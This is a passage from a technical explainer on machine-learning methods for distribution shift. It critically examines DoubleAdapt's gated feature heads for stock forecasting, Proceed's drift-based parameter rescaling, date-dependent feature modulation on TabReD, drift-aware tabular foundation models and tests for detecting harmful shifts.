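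## How does a multi-head feature transformation work?

A multi-head feature transformation contains several affine maps, called heads, and a gate that uses the input to set how much each head contributes. For example, suppose half of a hospital's blood pressure monitors read 10 mmHg too high and the other half are accurate. A single affine map can't correct both halves, because subtracting 10 from every reading would make the accurate ones too low. Two maps can, if something in each record shows which kind of monitor took the reading.

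Zhao, Kong and Shen (2023), in *DoubleAdapt*, built such a transformation for forecasting share prices. (Lifan Zhao is not the Zhao who built the counterexample with swapped labels.) DoubleAdapt uses forecast errors to fit its maps, rather than matching distributions as CORAL and optimal transport do. It can do this because forecasts can soon be checked against actual share prices.

### The forecasting task

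The label is a share's relative price change over the next day:

y = (tomorrow's price − today's price)/today's price

The features are six indicators for each of the past 60 days, or 360 numbers per share. The indicators are the opening, closing, highest, lowest and average traded price, and the trading volume. Zhao and colleagues used two sets of Chinese shares, the CSI 300 (the 300 largest) and the CSI 500 (the next 500). They trained on data from 2008 to 2014, validated on data from 2015 and 2016, and tested on data from January 2017 to July 2020.

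Markets change, so a forecaster of this kind needs regular updates. Retraining it from scratch on the whole history is slow and usually leaves out the newest data, which serve as the validation set. Plain updating, which adjusts the current model on only the latest data, is fast, but it fits the model to last month's data when the forecasts are for next month. DoubleAdapt is designed to reduce the harm from that mismatch. It updates the model every 20 trading days, or about once a month.

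### Heads, prototypes and a gate

The feature layer replaces each input x with

x̃ = x + s₁(W₁x + b₁) + … + s_N(W_N x + b_N)

Each bracket is one head, with its own matrix W and vector b. The weights s are positive and sum to 1. The formula adds a correction to x, so heads that output zero leave the input unchanged.

The gate sets the weights by comparing x with N learned vectors, the prototypes, one for each head. It first computes the cosine of the angle between x and each prototype p:

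cᵢ = (pᵢ · x)/(length of pᵢ × length of x)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The weights are then

sᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ)/(exp(c₁/τ) + … + exp(c_N/τ))

where τ is a fixed number, the temperature. A low temperature gives most of the weight to the closest prototype, and a high one spreads it evenly. Zhao and colleagues used eight heads and a temperature of 10. They expected different heads to suit different inputs, for example by damping abnormal values, leaving reliable ones alone or treating shares from one industry alike.

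The layer transforms each day's six indicators separately, using the same heads for all 60 days but new gate weights for each day. Each head therefore needs a 6 × 6 matrix, and the eight heads and their prototypes have 384 learnable parameters in total. Transforming all 60 days together would require 360 × 360 matrices and over a million parameters.

### One input through two heads

Suppose a share has just two features, standardised price and volume, with values x = (0.6, 0.8). Head 1 has the prototype (1, 0) and halves both features, so its correction is −0.5x = (−0.3, −0.4). Head 2 has the prototype (0, −1) and adds 1 to volume, so its correction is (0, 1).

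The input has length 1, so its cosines with the two prototypes are 0.6 and −0.8. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20, and the result is

(0.6, 0.8) + 0.80 × (−0.3, −0.4) + 0.20 × (0, 1) = (0.36, 0.68)

At a temperature of 10, the weights are 0.535 and 0.465, and the result is (0.44, 1.05). Equal weights would give (0.45, 1.10), which is almost the same.

For a share with the same price but low volume, x = (0.6, −0.8), the weight of head 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.45 at a temperature of 1, but only from 0.535 to 0.495 at a temperature of 10.

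The cosine doesn't depend on the length of x, so (6, 8) gets the same weights as (0.6, 0.8). The gate can weight one direction, such as high price with low volume, differently from another, but it gives moderate and extreme values in the same direction the same weights. It therefore can't serve one of the purposes Zhao and colleagues had in mind, which was to damp only the extremes.

### Adjusting the labels

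The relation between features and label can also change from month to month. DoubleAdapt therefore has a second layer with a scale γ and an offset β for each head, which adjusts last month's labels before the model learns from them:

ỹ = s₁(γ₁y + β₁) + … + s_N(γ_N y + β_N)

If prices overreacted to good news last month, for instance, the layer could shrink those price changes. (In the code, the labels have their own gate, which uses a compressed version of all 360 features.) The model then learns to forecast adjusted labels, so its output has to go back to the original scale. The formula for this is

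forecast = s₁(output − β₁)/γ₁ + … + s_N(output − β_N)/γ_N

Each term inverts one head, but averaging these inverses does not generally undo the averaged transformation. Suppose two heads have equal weight, scales of 0.5 and 2, and no offset. The forward transformation turns a label of 2 into 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. The averaged inverse then turns 2.5 into 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 3.125 instead of 2. With positive scales and no offsets, the round trip increases the magnitude of every nonzero label unless all the scales are equal.

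An exact inverse is easy to compute because the gate depends only on x. It subtracts the weighted average of the offsets, then divides by the weighted average of the scales. The error in DoubleAdapt's version is probably small, because training penalises adjusted labels that differ greatly from the originals. With scales of 0.9 and 1.1, for example, the exaggeration is only 1%.

### Learning from the next month's error

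DoubleAdapt is a form of meta-learning, which trains a system on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to the next one. Each task here is to learn from one month and forecast the following one:

1. The two layers transform last month's features and labels.
2. The forecasting model starts from a stored set of parameters and takes one gradient step, a small adjustment of every parameter that reduces its error on the transformed data.
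3. The adjusted model forecasts the new month. Its inputs pass through the same feature layer, and its outputs go back through the label layer.
4. When the outcomes arrive, a second gradient step uses the forecast errors to update the stored parameters, the heads and the prototypes.

Training therefore has two levels. Step 2 fits the model to last month's data, while step 4 improves the starting point and the layers so that the next fit produces better forecasts.

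A one-parameter model shows how this differs from plain updating. Suppose the model forecasts the same number for every share, its stored value is 2, and last month's outcomes averaged 4. If step 2 moves the value halfway from 2 to 4, the adjusted model forecasts 3. The new month's outcomes then average 6, so the forecast was 3 too low. If step 4 raises the stored value by a tenth of that error, the next month's fit starts from 2.3. Plain updating would start from 3, the value fitted to the earlier month.

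Zhao and colleagues approximate step 4 to save time. A full calculation would include how the feature layer changed last month's data and how those data then changed the model. For the feature layer, they leave out this effect and calculate only how the new month's forecasts would have changed if the layer had been slightly different and the adjusted model had stayed the same. The layer therefore learns much as the first layer of an ordinary network does.

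### How much did forecasts improve?

The main measure is the information coefficient (IC). For each day, it is the correlation across all shares between the forecasts and the actual price changes:

IC = average of (forecast − mean forecast)(change − mean change)/(SD of forecasts × SD of changes)

Zhao and colleagues then average the IC over all test days. If the forecasts for three shares are 1, 2 and 3 and the actual changes are 2, 1 and 3, the IC is 0.5. Multiplying every forecast by ten does not change it. Share prices are very hard to predict, so typical values are far below 0.5. An IC of 0.07 means that the forecasts account for about 0.5% of the variance between shares.

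The table compares DoubleAdapt with five alternatives. The first three columns give the IC, averaged over ten runs, and the last gives the total computing time for updates in the test period. The GRU is a network that reads the 60 days in order and keeps a running summary. DDG-DA retrains on past data reweighted to resemble predicted future data, MetaCoG adjusts masks over a model's parameters, and C-MAML uses a learned starting point without data layers.

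| Method | GRU, CSI 300 | GRU, CSI 500 | Transformer, CSI 300 | Seconds (GRU, CSI 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.0629 | 0.0669 | 0.0449 | 6,064 |
| DDG-DA | 0.0623 | 0.0666 | 0.0420 | 6,719 |
| Plain updating | 0.0633 | 0.0637 | 0.0431 | 58 |
| MetaCoG | 0.0560 | 0.0603 | 0.0463 | 59 |
| C-MAML | 0.0638 | 0.0646 | 0.0479 | 62 |
| DoubleAdapt | 0.0687 | 0.0686 | 0.0516 | 61 |

DoubleAdapt had the highest IC with all four forecasting models on both sets of shares. Its lead over the next-best method was 0.0037 to 0.0049 on the CSI 300 but only 0.0004 to 0.0017 on the CSI 500. In a simulated portfolio of CSI 300 shares, the GRU's annual return above the market was 13.0% with DoubleAdapt, 11.7% with plain updating and 9.3% with full retraining.

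The speed advantage is clearer. Updating took 61 seconds in total, about a hundredth of the time full retraining took, after 356 seconds of initial training. The time for each update depends only on the newest data, while full retraining gets slower as the history grows. This makes frequent updates practical, and updating every five trading days gave better forecasts than updating every 20.

### Which parts produce the gain?

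Zhao and colleagues started with plain updating and added the parts one at a time, using the GRU on the CSI 300. They also reported results separately for "gradual" and "abrupt" shifts.

| Version | All periods | Gradual shifts | Abrupt shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 0.0633 | 0.0643 | 0.0690 |
| Data layers only | 0.0659 | 0.0708 | 0.0690 |
| Learned starting point only | 0.0658 | 0.0703 | 0.0681 |
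| Starting point and label layer | 0.0660 | 0.0714 | 0.0680 |
| Starting point and feature layer | 0.0678 | 0.0740 | 0.0694 |
| Full method, one head | 0.0684 | 0.0744 | 0.0710 |
| Full method, eight heads | 0.0687 | 0.0755 | 0.0699 |

The full method with one head achieves 0.0051 of the total gain of 0.0054. The other seven heads add 0.0003, which could easily be noise, since the table gives no measure of variation between runs. In a separate test, two heads did worse on average than one, although their best run beat every other setting.

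Eight heads did better than one under gradual shifts and worse under abrupt ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the worse performance to overfitting, because a more complex layer can fit patterns that don't last.

However, the names of the two groups are misleading. Zhao and colleagues measured how much a plain update on one month's data changed the error on the next month. They labeled the quarter of periods where updating helped most "gradual" and the quarter where it helped least or did most harm "abrupt". This definition doesn't measure the distance between distributions, so a month of unusually noisy prices could count as an abrupt shift. Plain updating even had a higher IC in the abrupt group (0.0690) than in the gradual one (0.0643). The test period contains only about 43 updates, so each group has about 11.

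With this definition, DoubleAdapt helped most where plain updating already helped, raising the IC by 0.0112 in the gradual group and by only 0.0009 in the abrupt group. It therefore offers little protection against sudden changes.

### Do the eight heads act differently?

The temperature limits how much the gate can favour one head. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so a head gets its largest possible weight when its own cosine is 1 and the other seven are −1. It gets its smallest when these are reversed. For eight heads, the limits are:

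| Temperature | Smallest possible weight | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.886 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.514 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.149 |
| Infinite | 0.125 | 0.125 |

At the temperature of 10 used for the main results, every head therefore has a weight between about 0.105 and 0.149, whatever the input. If all the weights were exactly 0.125, the layer would be a single affine map:

x̃ = (I + average of the W matrices) x + average of the b vectors

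where I is the identity matrix. At 10 the layer is close to this map, provided that the heads have moderate values. That fits the tiny difference between one head and eight.

Heads that make very large adjustments could avoid this limit. With one feature and two heads at a temperature of 10, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45 for positive inputs, and the reverse for negative ones. If the first head subtracts 10.03 and the second adds 10.03, the layer lowers positive inputs by 1 and raises negative inputs by 1. This is the piecewise affine map that swapped the labels in the earlier counterexample. Ruling out something similar in DoubleAdapt would require inspecting the learned heads, whose size Zhao and colleagues do not report.

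Zhao and colleagues' tests of the temperature support the same conclusion as the calculation. The worst setting was 0.5, and they describe very high temperatures, even infinite ones, as always safe. They attribute the poor result at 0.5 to each input passing through just one head, which leaves each head too few examples to learn from. But even at 0.5, a head gets more than half the weight only if its cosine is about 0.97 higher than those of the other seven, assuming these are equal, so most inputs may still use several heads. They also report that, with a well-chosen temperature such as 1, several heads can beat one by a larger margin, which is better evidence for the gate than the main results are.

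### Does the layer bring the two months closer together?

Zhao and colleagues say that the feature layer narrows the gap between last month's data and next month's by moving both to a common distribution. Whether it can depends on how one measures the gap.

The layer applies the same invertible function to both months, so it can't change the proportion of cases in each group. If 30% of stocks had high trading volume last month and 50% have it this month, that difference remains after the transformation. The same is true of every other event, so the total variation distance between the months stays the same.

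The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence doesn't change either. If p and q are the densities of the two distributions, it is the average of log(p/q) over the first. A smooth invertible map rescales both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. More generally, the data-processing inequality shows that applying the same function to both distributions cannot increase either measure. Since this holds for both an invertible map and its inverse, the map leaves both measures unchanged.

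Adding the label layer doesn't change this conclusion. If the layer has an exact inverse, converting the forecasts back is equivalent to adjusting the new month's labels by the same rule as the old month's. The features and labels of both months then go through the same invertible map, which doesn't change the distance between the two joint distributions.

CORAL avoids this limit because it transforms only one of the two datasets. DoubleAdapt could avoid it only with a non-invertible map, which discards information, for example by multiplying trading volume by zero. Discarding volume could help if it has changed and its relation to prices is unreliable, but this removes the feature instead of aligning it.

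An invertible map can shrink distances that depend on the features' units, such as the Wasserstein distance and MMD with a fixed kernel, but it doesn't make the months any harder to tell apart for a classifier that can adjust to the new scale. Zhao and colleagues measured only the forecasts, so their results don't show that the transformation brought the months closer together by any measure.

### What else could explain the gain?

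With one head, the layer doesn't let the GRU represent anything new. A GRU begins by multiplying each day's indicators by a matrix V and adding a constant c. If an affine map comes first, the result is

V(Ax + b) + c = (VA)x + (Vb + c)

which is again a matrix times x plus a constant. The GRU could have learned these values itself. The one-head feature layer must therefore help by changing how the model learns.

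A feature layer can change the scale of the features so that the monthly update learns quickly from some and slowly from others, without bringing the months any closer together. Suppose a forecast is w × (a × x), where a is the scale set by the layer and w is the model's parameter. The forecast's slope in x is then a × w. If a doubles, the same error produces a gradient for w twice as large, and each change in w has twice the effect on the slope, so one gradient step moves the slope four times as far. Because of the approximation in step 4, training doesn't optimize for this effect, but it can still occur.

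The layer also changes at a different pace from the rest of the model. It skips the monthly fit in step 2 and learns only in step 4, with a learning rate ten times that of the stored parameters. The layer may preserve patterns that last for years while the GRU adapts to recent ones.

A test by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They froze the data layers at the start of the test period and updated only the stored parameters. With a suitable learning rate, performance matched the best they achieved when updating both. Layers trained on data up to 2016 could therefore work unchanged until 2020. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the layers had learned recurring patterns of shift. The layers may equally have learned a good fixed way to prepare the data, which would help even if the market never changed.

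The comparisons do not include a fairer control, in which plain updating would get an extra linear layer with its own learning rate and the same training beforehand. There is better evidence that the learned starting point is a separate cause, since it raised the IC from 0.0633 to 0.0658 without any data layers.

### When does meta-learning help?

In a test on American shares, meta-learning had a much larger effect without any feature layer. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Adapting to the Unknown*, trained models on some companies in the S&P 500 index and tested them on others in a later year. A GRU had an IC of 0.0066 after ordinary training and 0.0487 after meta-learning on random groups of examples. Grouping the examples by similarity, and including tasks that went from one group to a very different one, raised the IC to 0.0550. These figures are optimistic because the table gives each method's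 result at the sampling interval that worked best for it. When the same team predicted prices instead of returns, meta-learning often did no better than ordinary training.

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, ran a more controlled comparison. The task was to decide whether a five-second recording of ground motion contained a seismic signal or only noise. They simulated signals under 243 combinations of source and ground structure, hid them in real noise, and set aside 102 combinations that differed from the rest for testing. They also tested on real earthquakes. Every model, including those trained in the ordinary way, could adjust to each new task using a few labelled examples.

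Meta-learning adapted faster and overfitted less when data were scarce or the network was small. With more data and larger networks, this advantage mostly disappeared. On the real earthquakes, when each task had plenty of labelled data, training a new model from scratch beat both approaches.

Myren and colleagues also tested whether more varied training tasks help. Variety improved accuracy on the real earthquakes but reduced it on the simulated test tasks. In both cases, the training set that more closely resembled the test tasks worked better. Zhao and colleagues suggest shuffling past months to prepare DoubleAdapt for arbitrary shifts. If the earthquake result also holds for shares, shuffling helps only to the extent that it produces shifts like future ones.

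### DoubleAdapt in other markets

In *InvariantStock*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested DoubleAdapt against their own method on much broader sets of shares. InvariantStock takes the opposite approach to shifts, selecting only features whose relation to returns stays the same from month to month. On about 4,000 Chinese shares from 2020 to October 2022, DoubleAdapt had an IC of 0.0376, compared with 0.0576 for InvariantStock and 0.0331 for FactorVAE, the forecasting model InvariantStock builds on. A simulated DoubleAdapt portfolio earned 17.0% a year, compared with 12.6% for holding every share in equal amounts.

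On American shares from 2021 to January 2024, DoubleAdapt's IC was only 0.0114, though still the highest of the four methods. Its rank IC, which correlates the rankings of forecasts and price changes, was the lowest, at −0.0127. A few shares with very large price changes can make IC positive while rank IC is negative, because they affect IC far more than rank IC. The American data had only six features, all based on price and volume, and InvariantStock also did much worse there than in China.

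These results show that DoubleAdapt's forecasts have some value outside the original test. Cao and colleagues did not include plain updating or DoubleAdapt without its data layers, so we can't tell whether those layers are responsible.

MetaDA, a successor to DoubleAdapt, uses gate and feature heads of the same form, so the shared-map argument applies to them as well, but it changes the data the model learns from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Learning of Stock Trends via Meta-Learning with Dynamic Adaptation*, argue that some market patterns return after a long absence, so last month's data are not always the best guide. MetaDA summarises each past month as a vector and predicts the coming month's vector from the recent sequence. It then finds the most similar past month and adds its data to last month's for the gradient step. If the match looks unreliable, it uses last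 month's data alone. Huang and colleagues report better forecasts than earlier updating and retraining methods.

### Changing the model instead of the data

Waiting for outcomes is a larger problem when forecasts reach further ahead. A model that forecasts the next 24 hours can't fully check a forecast until a day later, so the newest complete example is always a day old. Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, compared models updated on the newest complete example with models updated as if the outcomes of the previous forecast were already known, which is impossible in practice. The realistic updates gave an average error about twice as large.

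Their method, Proceed, estimates what has changed during the delay and adjusts the model before it makes the forecast:

1. It updates the model with a gradient step on the newest complete example.
2. One small network summarises that example as a vector, and another summarises the current inputs. The difference between the two vectors represents the drift.
3. A third network turns this difference into scaling factors for the model's parameters.
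4. The rescaled model makes the forecast, and Proceed then discards the rescaling.

Each layer of the model gets one factor for each of its inputs and one for each of its outputs. Suppose a layer computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, the input factors are 1.1 and 0.9, and the output factor is 1.2. The new weights are 2 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 2.64 and 3 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 3.24. Multiplying x₁ by 1.1, x₂ by 0.9 and the layer's result by 1.2 has the same effect. Zhao and Shen use this equivalence to speed up training.

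Rescaling the parameters therefore also rescales features, both at the input and inside the network. The scaling factors depend on the estimated drift, so the same reading can be scaled differently at different times, and the limit on DoubleAdapt's shared map doesn't apply.

Zhao and Shen train the three small networks on pairs of past examples in random order, which creates many artificial drifts, and freeze the networks before deployment. They reason that even when a future state is entirely new, the change that led to it may resemble an earlier change. Their ablation gives this some support. When the scaling factors depended only on the current inputs rather than on the difference, the error was 6.5% higher with PatchTST and 1.2% higher with iTransformer, another forecasting transformer.

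Proceed reduced the average error on electricity, transformer, weather and traffic data by 42.3% for a convolutional network, 10.3% for PatchTST and 12.9% for iTransformer, compared with models that never updated. Much of this reduction comes simply from updating the model. On electricity consumption, the convolutional network's error in predicting the next 24 values was 57.8 without updates, 6.3 with plain gradient steps and 5.9 with Proceed.

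The rescaling itself contributes less. Without it, the average error was 4.9% higher for PatchTST and 7.3% higher for iTransformer. For PatchTST, the difference was 8.6% on one set of transformer data but only 0.6% on weather data. All the models already used RevIN, so these gains are in addition to those from correcting the level and spread of each window. The tests also favour methods that update, because the models were trained on only the first fifth of each series and then had to forecast the last three quarters.

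## Should the transformation depend on the date?

Proceed estimates drift from the latest data. The date is a simpler guide and is always available. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Hao-Run Cai and Ye (2025) distinguish a feature's objective meaning, such as the amount of a salary, from its subjective meaning, such as whether that amount counts as high at the time. A salary of 60,000 may be high in one year and ordinary ten years later, so they make the transformation of each number depend on the date.

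### A different map for each date

For each feature x, the method computes

x̃ = γ × YJ(x; λ) + β

A small network produces the scale γ, the shift β and the power λ from the date, with separate values for each feature. YJ is the Yeo–Johnson transformation:

YJ(x; λ) = ((x + 1)^λ − 1)/λ if x is 0 or more

YJ(x; λ) = −((1 − x)^(2−λ) − 1)/(2 − λ) if x is negative

When λ = 1, YJ leaves x unchanged, so the whole map is affine. A λ below 1 compresses high values, and a λ above 1 stretches them.

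Suppose salaries, in thousands, averaged 40 in 2015 with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 in 2025 with a standard deviation of 15. With λ = 1, a shift of −4 in both years, and a scale of 1/10 in 2015 and 1/15 in 2025, each salary becomes the number of standard deviations it is above or below that year's average. A salary of 60 becomes 2 in 2015 but 0 in 2025, and a salary of 90 becomes 2 in 2025. The model can then use the same rule for "well paid" in every year.

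The power matters when the distribution changes shape. On some fixed scale, a low, a middling and a high salary might be 0, 1 and 2 in 2015, but 0, 3 and 8 in 2025 because top salaries have pulled away. No affine map can turn the second set into the first. With λ = 0.5, YJ turns 0, 3 and 8 into 0, 2 and 4, and a scale of 0.5 then gives 0, 1 and 2. (NoRIN's curve can also change the shape of a distribution.)

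The small network receives only the date, not each year's average salary. Training adjusts it together with the rest of the model to reduce prediction errors on labelled data from past periods. This gives it an advantage over moment matching and RevIN, which remove a change in level whether or not it matters for prediction. If people with the same salary defaulted on loans equally often in 2015 and 2025, training on the labels would tend to leave salaries unchanged.

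### Extrapolating the map

Unlike DoubleAdapt's shared map, a map that depends on the date can transform training and deployment data differently, so it can increase the overlap between their distributions. But the deployment dates have no labels yet, so the map has to extrapolate from the training dates.

Cai and Ye represent the date by sine and cosine waves that repeat every year, month, week and day, plus a trend that rises steadily with time. The waves carry a pattern learned in one December over to the next, provided the training data cover a whole cycle. The trend is riskier. Suppose the network has learned that the scale for salaries falls in a straight line from 1/10 in 2015 to 1/15 in 2025. In 2030 the scale is 0.05. If salaries keep growing at the old pace, their average is 70 and their standard deviation 17.5, and the average salary becomes 0.05 × 70 − 4 = −0.5 instead of 0. By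 2045 the scale is zero and every salary gets the same value. A burst of inflation would cause errors much sooner, because current salaries don't affect the transformation.

### Feature-wise linear modulation

The method extends an idea from image research. In *FiLM*, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) built a system that answers questions about pictures. One network takes the question as input and outputs a γ and a β for each feature in a second network that processes the picture. A question about colour can thus amplify some features and switch off others. On CLEVR, a test with computer-generated pictures of simple objects, this feature-wise linear modulation reduced the error from 4.5% to 2.3%. Cai and Ye replace the question with the date and add the power.

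It would be simpler to append the date to the model's inputs, but Perez and colleagues point out that appending information only shifts features. The first layer of a network would compute

w × salary + v × date + c

so the date adds the same amount to every salary. That is enough if everyone's salary rises by 20. In the example above, the scale also has to change, and the later layers of the network would have to learn this.

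### Testing on later data

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare tabular models. They judged that 53 could drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to train on the past and test on the future. They therefore assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, four from Kaggle competitions and four from a large technology company. Each has 98 to 1,026 features. They trained models on the oldest data, used the next oldest for validation (choosing settings and when to stop training) and tested on the newest.

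Time order matters when splitting the data because a random split puts rows from the same week into both the training and the test data. When Rubachev and colleagues switched from random to time-ordered splits, XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on most of the datasets. Models that predict from similar past cases had done well on older benchmarks but did worse than a plain neural network on these datasets.

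Alignment without dates did not help either. Rubachev and colleagues divided the training period into nine parts and used Deep CORAL to make a network's internal features similar across them. On average, the aligned network did no better than the same network without alignment, and its error on house prices was higher (0.265 versus 0.251). This version used no deployment data, so it tests only whether making features similar across past periods improves predictions for the next one.

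### Does modulation improve predictions?

Cai and Ye compared 20 combinations of model and date treatment on TabReD. The table shows two tree methods, CatBoost and XGBoost, and three versions of TabM, which combines several small neural networks. "Date appended" means that the waves and the trend are extra inputs, as in the earlier paper *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025). Scores are AUC for the first three tasks (higher is better) and root-mean-square error for the other five (lower is better).

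| Task | CatBoost | XGBoost | TabM | TabM, date appended | TabM, modulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home insurance purchase | 0.9639 | 0.9625 | 0.9640 | 0.9629 | 0.9641 |
| Use of a shopping offer | 0.6242 | 0.6199 | 0.6325 | 0.6271 | 0.6318 |
| Loan default | 0.8620 | 0.8644 | 0.8290 | 0.8363 | 0.8457 |
| House price | 0.2292 | 0.2262 | 0.2306 | 0.2321 | 0.2285 |
| Restaurant cooking time | 0.4792 | 0.4792 | 0.4813 | 0.4791 | 0.4773 |
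| Grocery delivery time | 0.5495 | 0.5520 | 0.5500 | 0.5488 | 0.5491 |
| Driving time | 0.1610 | 0.1610 | 0.1612 | 0.1609 | 0.1610 |
| Temperature | 1.4654 | 1.4700 | 1.4887 | 1.4812 | 1.4794 |
| Average rank of 20 | 4.375 | 6.375 | 7.25 | 5.125 | 3.50 |

Modulation improved TabM's average rank from 7.25 to 3.50, ahead of CatBoost at 4.375, but TabM's scores improved by only about 0.6% on average, and nearly half of that came from loan default. Tree models still did better on loan default, house prices and temperature, and modulation made TabM slightly worse on shopping offers. The tree models received no date, so we can't tell how much it would have helped them.

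A plain neural network gained more, 2.09% on average, when Cai and Ye modulated its inputs, internal features and outputs. Modulating the raw inputs alone gave 1.83%, the outputs alone 1.02%, and the internal features alone 0.26%. They suggest that later corrections are less effective once the first layers have processed misaligned inputs. For TabM they modulated only the raw inputs, because it encodes numbers with periodic functions, and the mean and spread of the encoded values no longer have a clear meaning.

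About two thirds of the 2.09% average gain came from house prices, where the error fell by 11%. The average gain over the other seven tasks was 0.8%. The salary argument applies naturally to house prices, but the plain network was also weak on this task, with an error of 0.264 before modulation compared with 0.244 for a linear model.

On loan default, the plain network had an AUC of 0.551, and modulation raised it to 0.553. Rubachev and colleagues had reached 0.855 with a plain network, but they used a special encoding of numerical features. Cai and Ye left it out to compare all models on equal terms. In an earlier paper, Cai and Ye attribute the low score to the rarity of defaults, which a plain network handles badly without such an encoding. A good fixed encoding can evidently help far more than modulation.

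Across the eight tasks, modulation did significantly better than using no date for the plain network (p = 0.003), but the result for TabM was borderline (p = 0.063). Modulation did not differ significantly from appending the date for either model (p = 0.11 and 0.29). With only eight tasks, the test could easily miss a real difference. Cai and Ye show feature distributions moving closer together only in synthetic data, so the gains on TabReD may not come from alignment.

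### Which past data to train on

The choice of training data affected TabM more than modulation did. Suppose a company has labelled data from January to June and will use its model in July. Under TabReD's original split, the model might train on January to April and be validated on May and June, so it would never learn from the two months most like July. Cai and Ye's earlier paper instead trains on the latest data and validates on the oldest.

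The reversed split improved 11 models by an average of 2.18%. Choosing the validation data at random gave almost the same average improvement (2.17%), but it raised the standard deviation of the results by 154%, compared with 17% for the reversed split. TabM gained 1.25% from the reversed split, about twice what modulation later added, and CatBoost gained 2.37%.

Validating on older data assumes that how much two periods differ depends mainly on the time between them. Cai and Ye found this pattern in most of the datasets. It did not hold for house prices or shopping offers, where the number of records varied most over time.

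The reversed split lowered TabM's AUC on one task, loan default, from 0.855 to 0.829, and modulation then raised it to 0.846. This was TabM's largest gain from modulation, but it recovered only part of what the reversed split had lost. Cai and Ye repeated their comparison with the other two splits. The average gain from modulation, calculated from TabM's scores, was about 0.4% with the original split and 0.1% with random splits.

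Adding the date helped less than reversing the split. In the earlier paper, adding a raw timestamp, or the year, month, day and time as separate numbers, made predictions slightly worse on average. Adding the waves and trend improved the plain network by 1.31% and TabM by only 0.07%. About three quarters of the plain network's gain again came from house prices.

The waves did change what the plain network learned. On the home insurance data, its internal features had distinguished weekdays from weekends but lost the yearly cycle and finer differences between days. With the waves, they also separated individual days of the week.

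### Models trained on simulated shifts

Developers train a tabular foundation model once on a very large number of synthetic tables, and users don't have to fit it to each new dataset. They supply labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and the model uses the labelled rows as examples.

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained such a model to continue trends. They generated each synthetic table from a random causal network and used a second random network to change some of its connections over time. Every row had a time index, so the model could learn how relations between features and labels tend to drift and adjust its predictions for dates after the last labelled row.

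On eight synthetic test datasets, Helli and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.844 for later periods, compared with 0.749 for the best rival. On ten real datasets, the AUCs were 0.822 and 0.820, although the gap in accuracy was larger, at 0.736 compared with 0.712. They attribute the smaller gains on real data partly to weaker shifts, and partly to shifts that are more complex and harder to extrapolate. The amount of computation also grew with the square of the number of rows, so they had to use samples of some of the larger datasets.

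*TAFFY*, from October 2026, uses simulated shifts without dates. Half of its synthetic tasks can combine up to four versions of the same causal process. Some versions come from the reweighting described earlier, and others from changing how certain features arise. The rows are not labeled by version, so the model has to learn from the contrasts between them.

Adding this mixture improved TAFFY's average rank against four other foundation models from 2.40 to 2.17 on one collection of classification tasks. Changes to the network brought it to 2.07. The full model had the best average rank on all 11 collections in its tests, ahead of CatBoost and XGBoost. Those collections did not include TabReD, so these ranks are only weak evidence about predictions for later dates. TAFFY also has no separate input for time, so it could extrapolate a trend only if the features included the date or something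 that changes with it.

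## How can an operator check whether alignment has helped?

An operator sees a model's inputs as soon as they arrive, but the labels come late or never. For example, a bank may confirm a fraud only when the customer disputes the charge, and it learns of a loan default months after lending the money (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Until the labels arrive, the operator has to use unlabelled inputs, the model's outputs and old labelled data to judge whether alignment has helped.

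### Tests on the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single feature, *MAGDiff* (2023), a paper on detecting shifts, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of readings at or below each value z in the two datasets and returns the largest difference. Suppose blood pressure is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, and a new hospital's monitors read 10 mmHg too high. The largest difference is then about 0.20. With 200 readings from each hospital, chance alone would produce a difference above 0.14 only about once in 20 tests, so the test will usually detect the fault.

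A detected change does not always harm a model's performance. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), a test correctly detected a difference in viewing angle between two sets of photographs of objects, but the classifier still performed well on the new angles. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than covariate shift from label shift.

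In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests raise needless alarms for tabular foundation models. They used 14 datasets and called a shift benign if accuracy rose, or if it fell by less than 4.8 points. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy detected most of the harmful shifts, but it raised an alarm every time on five of the seven benign datasets. On one of these five, which contained census data on incomes, the model was 9.4 points more accurate after the shift.

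Their own detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new data while staying correct on some labelled training cases. If the new data resemble the old, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled cases stays high, so an unusually low error signals a shift. CALD avoided some of the needless alarms but still raised them almost every time on bank marketing and hospital readmission data. Nguyen and colleagues explain why no test on features can avoid needless alarms entirely. Accuracy changes only if the cases the model gets wrong become more or less common, but a feature test also responds to changes among the cases it gets right.

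These tests are even less useful after an alignment, because the alignment was meant to make the inputs match. At the covariate-shift hospital, the test finds no difference once the readings are aligned, even though the alignment has made the score worse. More inputs would not help, because they give information only about the input distribution, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026).

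### Estimating accuracy from confidence

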